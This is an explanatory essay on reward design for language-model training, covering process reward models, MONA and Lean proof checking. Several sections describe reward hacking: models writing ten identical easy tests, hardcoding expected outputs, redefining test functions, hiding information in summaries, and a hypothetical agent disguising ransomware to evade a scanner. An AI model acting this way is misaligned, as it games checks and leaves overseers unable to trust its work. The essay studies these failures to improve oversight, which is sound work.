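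Excluding such answers makes sense if the aim is to teach a model to write kernels, since a library call or an algebraic shortcut teaches it little. If the aim is fast programs, a designer could instead drop the rule about method and reward only the speedup above 1x. A copy of the original would then earn nothing, and a low-effort program almost nothing. But a correct kernel slower than PyTorch would also earn nothing, and a model produces many of those early in training. In small trials for Kevin, learning stalled even when the researchers removed only the 0.3 bonus for correctness and still rewarded speedups below 1x.

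When programs must contain custom kernels, a user can run KernelGym's check on each program a model produces, regardless of what the model learned in training. The profiler can also measure how much GPU time the custom kernels take. Neither the check nor the profiler can determine whether the task was sensible. Li and colleagues found nine flawed tasks in KernelBench, including one whose correct output was always zero. Their planning model sometimes detected this and instructed the coding model to write a kernel that filled the output with zeros. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a Triton version of that kernel would earn 5, the highest possible reward, if it did all the GPU work and ran at least three times as fast as the original program.

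## Grading the steps of mathematical reasoning

When a model solves a mathematics problem in ordinary language, it leaves no record of operations like the one a GPU program leaves. A designer who cares how the model reached its answer has to judge the written steps. Under process supervision, a grader gives credit for each step it approves, which makes the rule a soft permitted list.

The list of permitted methods rarely names specific ones. It is closer to a single rule, "any step that a competent reader would accept", and which steps that rule permits depends on what the grader compares them with. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a narrow version, in which the process reward is the share of steps that match the worked solution supplied with the problem.

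### How a grader learns to score steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a broader list. The researchers, at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly from a set of competition questions called MATH. Human labellers saw the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path.

The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress, and neutral if it met every condition except making progress. They marked all other steps negative. Taken literally, these criteria make a correct step negative if its calculation is hard to verify, so even this broad list excludes some sound work. In nearly all of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step.

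The researchers then trained a process reward model, a language model that reads a solution and predicts the label at the end of each step. It can score new solutions without a person. To find its weaknesses, they mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong answers that the current version of the model rated highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

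Human labels are expensive, so many later projects estimate them. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) samples 15 solutions per question and 8 completions from each step. If each solution has ten steps, that is 1,200 completions per question. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search, which explores many branching partial solutions, as the most effective automatic approach. But scores based on completions apply an outcome reward to each step, because they measure how often the step leads to the right answer rather than whether it is valid.

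### Two errors and a right answer

Suppose a baker fills 3 boxes, each with 6 rows of 4 cakes, and sells 20 of the cakes. The rest are worth £2 each. How much are they worth altogether? The answer is £104, and a model reaches it like this:

1. Each box holds 6 × 4 = 24 cakes.
2. Three boxes hold 24 × 3 = 62 cakes.
3. After the sale, 62 − 20 = 52 cakes are left.
4. At £2 each, they are worth 52 × 2 = £104.
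5. The answer is £104.

Step 2 should give 72, and step 3 should then subtract 20. The first error makes the count ten cakes too low and the second adds ten back, so the final answer is correct and an outcome reward gives full marks.

A human labeller would stop at step 2. Monte Carlo estimation would probably also catch step 2, since most completions from that step would calculate 62 − 20 = 42 and end at £84. But most completions from step 3 would double 52 and reach £104, so the second error would get a high score.

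*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines a correct step in a way that rules out such cases by assumption. One of its axioms is that a solution with any incorrect step has a wrong answer. A step is therefore correct if it appears in at least one solution with a right answer, which would make both of the baker errors correct.

Training or selection usually needs a single score for the whole solution. Suppose a grader estimates the five steps' probabilities of being correct as 0.98, 0.10, 0.15, 0.97 and 0.97. The table compares three ways of combining them, assuming that sound steps score 0.95 each and empty remarks 0.97.

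| Solution | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 0.77 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Twenty sound steps | 0.36 | 0.95 | 19.00 |
| The baker solution | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.17 |
| The baker solution with four empty remarks added | 0.01 | 0.10 | 7.05 |

If the probabilities are independent, the product estimates the probability that every step is correct, but it favours short solutions. The minimum does not depend on length. The sum rewards padding, and adding four empty remarks is enough to raise the flawed solution's score above that of the sound five-step solution. When Lightman and colleagues used their scores to choose among finished solutions, the product and the minimum did almost equally well, with 78.2% and 77.6% of the chosen solutions correct.

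The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its total reward. However, the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a solution with no steps gets the highest possible total.

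### How often right answers came from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). At DeepMind, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. For the purest outcome-based training, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers trained it to imitate the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. For process-based training, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people.

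The researchers also trained two reward models to score steps. One was trained only on whether the final answer was right, and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Either model could choose among 96 finished solutions or supply the reward for further training. Systems without a reward model chose the most common answer. Raters then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each system for wrong steps.

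| Training | How the answer was chosen | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
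| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The training methods in the first two rows produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but training on final answers alone produced wrong reasoning much more often. In one example, the model correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

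The brackets show how uncertain these figures are. The lower number includes only mistakes that both raters saw, and the higher number includes mistakes that either rater saw. The ranges in the first two rows overlap, so the size of the difference between those rows is doubtful.

The bottom two rows are more surprising, because a reward model trained only on final answers worked about as well as one trained on step labels. The answer-trained model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than computing the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

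Newer models seem to have less of this problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers and valid reasoning almost always went together on 500 MATH problems, although the judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the same study asked models to pick the better of two responses and explain why, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation. Guessing between two responses works half the time, but it rarely gives the right answer to a competition problem. Outcome rewards therefore discourage bad methods best when those methods rarely produce the right outcome.

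### Choosing solutions with a step grader

In the main result of Lightman and colleagues, a process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions that a fixed version of GPT-4 had written to each of 500 test problems. The solution it rated highest was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the reward model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

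Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels worked best, followed by a single label per solution from the same large model, and then by simple checks of the final answer. The researchers attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which an answer check marks as good.

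Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But they never used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their grader had to judge only a fixed supply of solutions. In one of their example problems, two people swap balls between bags. The solution counts 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10 and so gets a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3, but the grader missed the error and overrated the solution. A model rewarded by that grader could learn to make more errors of that kind.

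### DeepSeek's reasons for grading only answers

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 but abandoned them, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek agreed that such graders are good at ranking finished solutions, but found that in large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computing required. It published no figures from these attempts and said that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

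DeepSeek had seen a related failure with a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

R1-Zero's behaviour suggests another drawback of grading steps. During training, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, as the model learned to question its work and try alternatives. A grader that penalises every wrong step might have discouraged this habit, because it would penalise even the mistakes that lead to a correction.

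The reward for keeping to one language prescribes much less, because it restricts only the wording and leaves the argument free. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which mixed languages more and more without the reward and kept to one language with it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Because the rule restricts so little, these results are weak evidence about how grading each step would affect scores.

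### Rewarding steps without inviting padding

Researchers who returned to step rewards in 2025 and 2026 focused on reward hacking. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces much of it to the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of the rewards that follow. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on the OpenAI labels and used it to train three small Qwen models. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed almost at once, as the models learned to write thoughts about the problem without solving it.

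For example, suppose a model writes three introductory thoughts that score 0.5 each, followed by two flawed solution steps that score −0.6 and −0.4. The sum is 0.5, but it would be 1.5 if the model stopped after the introduction. Summing also gives the first thought positive credit even when the solution as a whole fails.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. In practice, they rescale each step's reward rᵢ before adding:

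rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. In the example, every step up to and including the worst one gets −0.6, and the step after it gets roughly zero. Adding more introductory thoughts does not increase the reward.

With this change, models trained on step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to match models trained on final answers. The best model was trained on step scores plus 10% of the answer-based rewards, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

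Using the minimum still leaves some incentive to avoid the problem. In the example, an introduction with no solution has a minimum of 0.5, as high as a complete solution whose steps all score 0.5. This may be why Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to one step or none, and why a few checks of the final answer helped. However, some long, highly repetitive solutions passed those checks, and enough such solutions could make training collapse within five updates.

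Padding is a more general risk. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates step rewards as easier to hack than outcome rewards checked against a known answer, because models can add wordy steps with no content. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that equal credit for each stage of a solution can leave a model stuck partway, so for one competition problem it gives five milestones weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The first two account for 17% of the milestone credit, compared with 40% under equal weights.

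A stronger safeguard is to give credit for steps only when the final answer is right, as *H²R* (2026) does. The full method scored 45.65%. Allowing partial credit for wrong answers reduced this to 41.30%, and adding the two rewards reduced it to 39.13%. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the differences may amount to two or three problems.

A gate of this kind doesn't affect the baker solution, because its answer is right. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) handles such cases by also grading the steps of correct solutions. Each correct thought earns *r* and each incorrect one loses *r*, where *r* is a constant times the share of solutions in the group that are right. This gives GRPO a training signal even when every answer in the group is correct. When every answer is wrong, *r* is zero, so the model can't earn credit for steps without producing any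 right answers. In wrong solutions, the method avoids penalising thoughts that don't match the final answer, because some may be useful ideas that the model didn't finish exploring.

None of these rules keeps the grader accurate as the model changes. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), which covers agent tasks rather than mathematics, the process reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The grader had been trained on 10,000 rollouts from an earlier model. Training several graders on different parts of the data didn't help, because all their scores rose together. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes using a process reward model's scores as the main reward as unsafe.

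The evidence that grading steps improves final results is therefore strong when the grades are used to choose among finished solutions, and weaker when they are used to train a model. The training gains are mostly in speed, come from small models, and are most convincing when the final answer also counts toward the reward. Whether a model could learn well from an overseer's approval without any outcome reward is a separate question.

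### Does the reasoning explain the answer?

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained a version of its reward model on final answers alone. This version chose among finished solutions nearly as well as the full version but scored 9.6% lower on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. An auditor who wants to know whether the reasoning is valid therefore probably needs step labels, though a developer who only wants right answers may not.

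Even with step labels, a high score is limited evidence of valid reasoning. In *H²R*, 34.2% of responses with wrong answers got high reasoning scores when the gate was absent. Their reasoning must have contained errors, unless the answer key was wrong. The grader was partly rewarding fluent, well-structured text. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because a program can check each step exactly.

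Even perfect grading of the written steps would not show whether the model used them to reach its answer. A model might recognise a familiar problem, recall that the answer is £104 and then write a valid derivation in which every step deserves full marks. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen in its activations.

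A model's written reasoning sometimes contradicts its final response. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes models that answer questions from supplied documents. In some cases, the reasoning concluded that the documents contained enough evidence, but the final response said there was no relevant information and refused to answer. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that supports the final decision. This encourages agreement between the reasoning and the response, which a model can also achieve by deciding first and writing suitable reasons afterwards.

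A more direct test would change a step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. If the baker solution were edited to say that 40 cakes were left and the model still answered £104, the written subtraction probably didn't produce the answer. An auditor should run this test outside training, since a model rewarded for passing it could learn to make its answers follow the text only when a step looks altered.

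An auditor checking a mathematical result may not need to know how the model found it, because a valid derivation justifies the answer regardless, and a reader can check the derivation without trusting the model. How the model produced the text matters more when a step reports an action, such as running a test or consulting a source, or when the auditor wants to use the reasoning to learn what the model was trying to do. Step rewards can make the text less useful for inferring the model's aims, because they encourage whatever reasoning the grader rates highly. The same concern applies to any reward on a model's private reasoning.

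## Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves in advance

Even when a grader scores every step, training usually credits each step with the rewards that follow, so training can reinforce a poorly graded step if it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes crediting each step only with its own reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

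Under MONA, each step receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's score for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written formula. Later events don't change the step's reward. The rule therefore works as a broad, soft list of permitted methods, covering any step that the overseer scores as useful.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step *i* favours the action with the highest expected value of:

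rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the end of the rollout)

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces this sum with:

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval of step *i*.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah stress that the approval must not depend on how the step turns out. The overseer may read the model's explanation or spend weeks researching the likely consequences, but a score based on the final result would reintroduce the later rewards. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers makes an exception for the immediate next state, such as the page that loads after a click.

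Many hacks need an early step whose benefit comes only later. An overseer who doesn't understand the hack has no reason to score the early step highly, so training doesn't reinforce it, even if she never notices anything wrong. A list of forbidden methods, by contrast, works only if the detector flags the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that starts sending ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developer penalises each detection. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, they argue, compressing the code earns no extra approval because the overseer sees no use for it. This works only if the compression and the scan fall in separate steps. If one step both compresses and sends the code, avoiding the penalty raises that step's own reward.

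### Writing easy tests and then passing them

In the main experiment, a model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model grades the tests, with instructions to check whether they are valid and correct but no instruction to check whether they are thorough. The reward for the code is the share of tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test grade has a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

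One problem asked for a function that sorts a list. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test.

The table gives invented rewards for the two choices, with γ set to 1.

| Tests written in step 1 | Weighted test grade | Code reward in step 2 | Total under ordinary training | Reward for step 1 under MONA |
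|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they raise the reward for step 2. MONA compares only the test grades, which are 0.09 for the varied tests and 0.08 for the easy ones, so it favours the varied tests. It then trains the model to write code that passes them. The grader's preference has little influence under ordinary training because passing one more test out of ten adds as much reward as raising the test grade from its minimum to its maximum.

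MONA gives the better result here only because the grader scores varied tests higher. The grader's written rubric gives 1 point to a test that is both valid and correct, and 0.3 to a test that is only valid or only correct. Ten copies of a correct easy test would average 1.0, while a varied set of ten with one wrong expected output would average 0.93. If the grader followed the rubric literally, MONA would also favour the easy tests.

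David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, told Filan (2025) that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He thinks the grader also had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, and that this is probably the main reason the hack didn't appear under MONA. He considers such a grader a reasonable stand-in for a person, who would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems fair, but it limits what the experiment can show. MONA kept later rewards from outweighing the overseer's preference for good tests, but it could not have given the overseer that preference.

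### Results from the test-writing and camera environments

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on 649 programming problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code influenced how the model wrote tests. They ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training achieved a higher training reward, but its code did worse on a separate set of reliable tests.

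The repeated easy tests appeared after about 500 training steps, but the tests had begun to cover fewer kinds of input earlier. One problem asked for code that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. After 300 to 400 steps, the model trained the ordinary way tested only single words and an empty string, while the model trained with MONA also tested whole sentences.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether approval can teach a model new skills. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. Much of the improvement under MONA therefore probably came from recovering an ability Gemini already had.

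The second environment is a 4 × 4 grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can avoid this by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole. Even 50 moves would reduce the reward by only 0.5, so the agent earns more by pushing in the second box.

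To simulate approval, the researchers calculated the reward that an ideal agent, which pushes in only one box, could still expect from each position. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to block the camera, but agents that optimised one step at a time did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released for a version with neural networks, ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% under MONA.

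MONA also worked on an agent that hacked every time at the start of training. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent already knows, as well as make the agent less likely to learn one.

This simulated overseer knows much more than a real one would, because its scores come from an agent that already does the task perfectly. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the scores, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a longer horizon that gave good performance without hacking. But they could check which horizons led to hacking, whereas a designer facing an unknown hack would have to guess which horizon was safe.

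In their third environment, which involved loan decisions, ordinary training taught a model to write a summary whose tone carried hidden information that it wasn't supposed to use, but MONA did not. In another environment, two models bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the models never settled on colluding, so the comparison was inconclusive.

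### Hacks that fit within one step

MONA is meant for hacks that require at least two steps, and it does not prevent hacks that the model can complete in one. In the test-writing environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The penalty for long code, not MONA, kept this from earning more reward. On LeetCode, models redefined the test function within a single response, so MONA would have made no difference there either.

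Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA's objective, an agent gains nothing by controlling later states or rewards. But it can still gain by influencing the approval of its current step, for instance by making a poor step look promising.

The designer decides how much a single step can contain. Lindner advised Filan to choose the largest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, a research agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and being judged on the result. An hour of work can include hundreds of commands, and any hack completed within that hour counts as a single-step hack under MONA.

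Multi-step hacks also remain possible. The first half of one might look like the best available step for unrelated reasons, and the second half may then need no planning. A model may also have goals that its training didn't reward, and choose steps that commit it to pursuing them later. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that the method offers no guarantees.

### Good strategies the overseer can't foresee

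In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible for a model trained with MONA to learn.

Suppose an unusual move wins 70% of games, but the overseer thinks it wins 40%. She correctly thinks a conventional move wins 55%, so MONA reinforces the conventional move. In ordinary training, the results of finished games could reveal the mistake, but under MONA they never affect the reward for the earlier move.

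The researchers reply that people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have thought of, so a model trained on their approval could still surpass them. They also prove a version of this claim. If the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over after that step, a perfectly trained model does at least as well as the expert.

The proof assumes that the approval is exact, so it doesn't cover the mistakes an overseer will sometimes make when she has to predict how well she would do. It also measures success by the specified reward, which the researchers don't trust in these environments.

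Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks Move 37 makes the drawback look larger than it is. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it once they had seen it, and Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time. Some openings that Go programs introduced were harder to appreciate, but people could often see their point by looking about ten moves ahead.

He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner called this a great proposal. It would be a much better test than the published environments of how much useful performance is lost under MONA. Winning at Go is exactly what the designer wants, so any strength lost would matter. The researchers designed the published environments so that the highest-reward strategies were hacks, and a model lost little of value by failing to learn them.

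In early 2025, the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on existing systems, because monitoring could probably still catch reward hacking before it did serious harm. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, whose results people can't evaluate reliably. For those systems, giving up some unexpected successes may be worthwhile, though nobody can calculate the trade-off from these experiments.

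### Letting outcomes back into the approval

A designer can recover some of the lost learning by giving the overseer more information about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer's prediction, if she finished the task herself | Gives no credit for plans she couldn't carry out |
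| The overseer's prediction, if the model continued | Gives no credit for plans whose value she can't see |
| A prediction by a market or a research team | May forecast a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The actual result when the overseer finishes the task | The model can steer her into completing a hack |
| The result when the model finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
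| The result when the model finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The main experiments with language models used the second method. The researchers also tested a method close to the fourth in the loan environment. An untrained copy of the model finished the task, and the copy's result served as the approval. Hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy's decision.

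Predictions can cause the same problem even when no one observes the result. Filan develops an objection that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised in 2020. Suppose a model proposes a business plan that will make money through fraud. An overseer who foresees neither the profit nor the fraud has no reason to favour the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. But an overseer who foresees only the profit will approve it. Better forecasting can therefore make approval less safe if it improves predictions of the reward faster than it improves understanding of how the plan earns it.

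Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market but thought it unlikely when a person thinks through the consequences. Filan's counterexample was a model that hands the work to another program or company. The overseer can see that the new program will pursue the stated goal, but not how. Lindner replied that approving such a step amounts to rewarding the outcome in advance. He said designers have to avoid this, but he had no general method for doing so. This seems a serious gap, because agents that write software routinely start other programs.

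### Approval from a trained model

People can't score every step of a large training run, so a developer would probably train a model to predict human approval. Heath tried this in the camera environment with two small classifiers. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second.

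In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. His figures for ordinary training and the original MONA come from the original researchers' released data, so they aren't an independent replication.

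The designer must also already know about the hack, because the second classifier has to learn what it looks like. Longer training would not fix this problem, which matters because MONA's main attraction was that it might work against hacks nobody could recognise.

In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked whether training would teach an agent to take actions that look good to its overseer but accomplish nothing. One of the researchers replied that a fairly weak agent would be more likely to become slightly inefficient. For example, if the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu while the agent is booking a restaurant table, she can approve going back at the next step.

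This addresses an overseer's occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If an overseer always overrates a certain kind of step, the model earns extra approval every time it takes one, and MONA has removed the later rewards that might have penalized that step. The researchers wanted to test the method in more realistic settings, but they struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time. The core team has since moved on to other work.

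### What an auditor can learn from the approvals

MONA can support the claim that each rewarded step looked acceptable to the overseer when the model took it. To defend this claim, an auditor needs both a record of the overseer's scores and evidence that the overseer gave them before seeing any later results.

The formula adds approval to the immediate reward, so a high immediate reward can outweigh low approval. A step with an immediate reward of 1.0 and an approval of 0.1 beats one with 0.2 and 0.7, even though the overseer much prefers the second. A gate that withholds all reward below a minimum approval would prevent this, but as with other gates, the model would learn nothing when every attempt falls below the minimum.

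An auditor can spot suspicious steps in the record without knowing what hack to look for. For example, anyone reading the test-writing log would notice ten identical tests, even without seeing the code that later passed them.

The claim is only as useful as the overseer is competent. An auditor can check the overseer's judgement by giving a sample of approved steps to more expert reviewers and counting how many they would have rejected. These reviewers can safely look at what happened afterwards, as long as their verdicts don't feed back into training. But for the highly capable systems MONA was meant for, there may be no reviewers more expert than the overseer. The auditor could then report what the overseer believed about each step, but not how often those beliefs were right.

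## Machine-checked proofs with a fixed list of axioms

An overseer can approve a bad step by mistake. In formal mathematics, a small program can approve each step of a proof instead, because the step either follows from fixed rules or doesn't. Many AI provers train with Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual.

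### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A Lean user first writes a statement in a language where every symbol has an exact definition. This example says that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line is the statement. The other lines are tactics, commands that reduce a goal to simpler ones. The tactic `intro h` assumes that P and Q hold and names the assumption h. Next, `constructor` splits the goal into two, Q and P. The last two lines prove Q with the second half of h and P with the first half.

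Lean's front end runs the tactics and builds a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a much simpler language. In that language, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term for this example is a function that takes a pair and swaps its parts. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks that the term proves the statement. The kernel has a fixed set of rules for building terms and rejects any term that breaks them.

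Tactics can therefore be long, clever or full of bugs without making Lean accept a false theorem, as long as the kernel checks what they produce. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, calls this untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base. A language model can also do the search.

Lean also allows axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Lean's *Axioms* lists three that ordinary mathematics uses:

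- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal after a user groups them together, as 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection that isn't empty, even if nobody can compute which one.

Users can declare more axioms, but Lean can't check whether they are consistent. With one false axiom, a user can prove that 2 = 5. Lean therefore tracks every axiom that a proof relies on, directly or through other theorems. An auditor can accept the three standard axioms and reject the rest. Comparator, a checking tool for Lean, has a setting called "permitted_axioms", and its documentation sets it to these three.

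### Why the list leaves the search free

The kernel's rules and the three axioms form a permitted list. In the invented example of 100 ways to pass a test suite, a permitted list of 40 methods excluded 30 sound ones. Lean's list excludes far fewer sound methods because its entries are very small steps instead of whole methods. Induction, proof by contradiction and new arguments all break down into the same steps, so they don't need their own entries.

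Machine checking also removes most of the difference between rewarding results and rewarding methods. A Lean proof is itself the sequence of steps, so a grader that checks the result has checked the method too, whereas test results don't show why a program passes. The designer can give 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, because the theorem follows from the axioms even if the model guessed, copied or tried tactics at random. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on Lean's community forum, GasStationManager (2025) observes that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof all appear to take their reward directly from the proof checker.

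This gives an auditor the strongest guarantee about method of any of the cases so far. It covers every accepted theorem individually, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate a rate from a sample.

### Rewarding individual tactics

A reward of 1 or 0 teaches a model little when nearly all its attempts fail. Lean provides more information because it reports which tactic caused an error. Kim and Yun (2026) turned these reports into rewards for individual steps in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Lean checks whether a step is valid, while the learned graders used for reasoning in ordinary language can only estimate this. A valid step may still not help complete the proof.

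In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, while the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The method lowers each score by the share of the group's proofs that succeeded, then adds the result to the usual GRPO score at the tactic's first token, which generally names the tactic.

Suppose 4 of 16 proofs succeed. GRPO alone gives each failed proof a score of about −0.58. With the step rewards, a sound tactic in a failed proof scores −0.88 at its first token and a faulty one −0.93, so training still discourages the sound tactic, only slightly less than the faulty one. The step rewards matter more when all 16 proofs fail, because GRPO alone then provides no training signal, but sound tactics still get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.10.

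Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. They then tested the models on miniF2F, a set of mostly olympiad-level problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome only | Tactics only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
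| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

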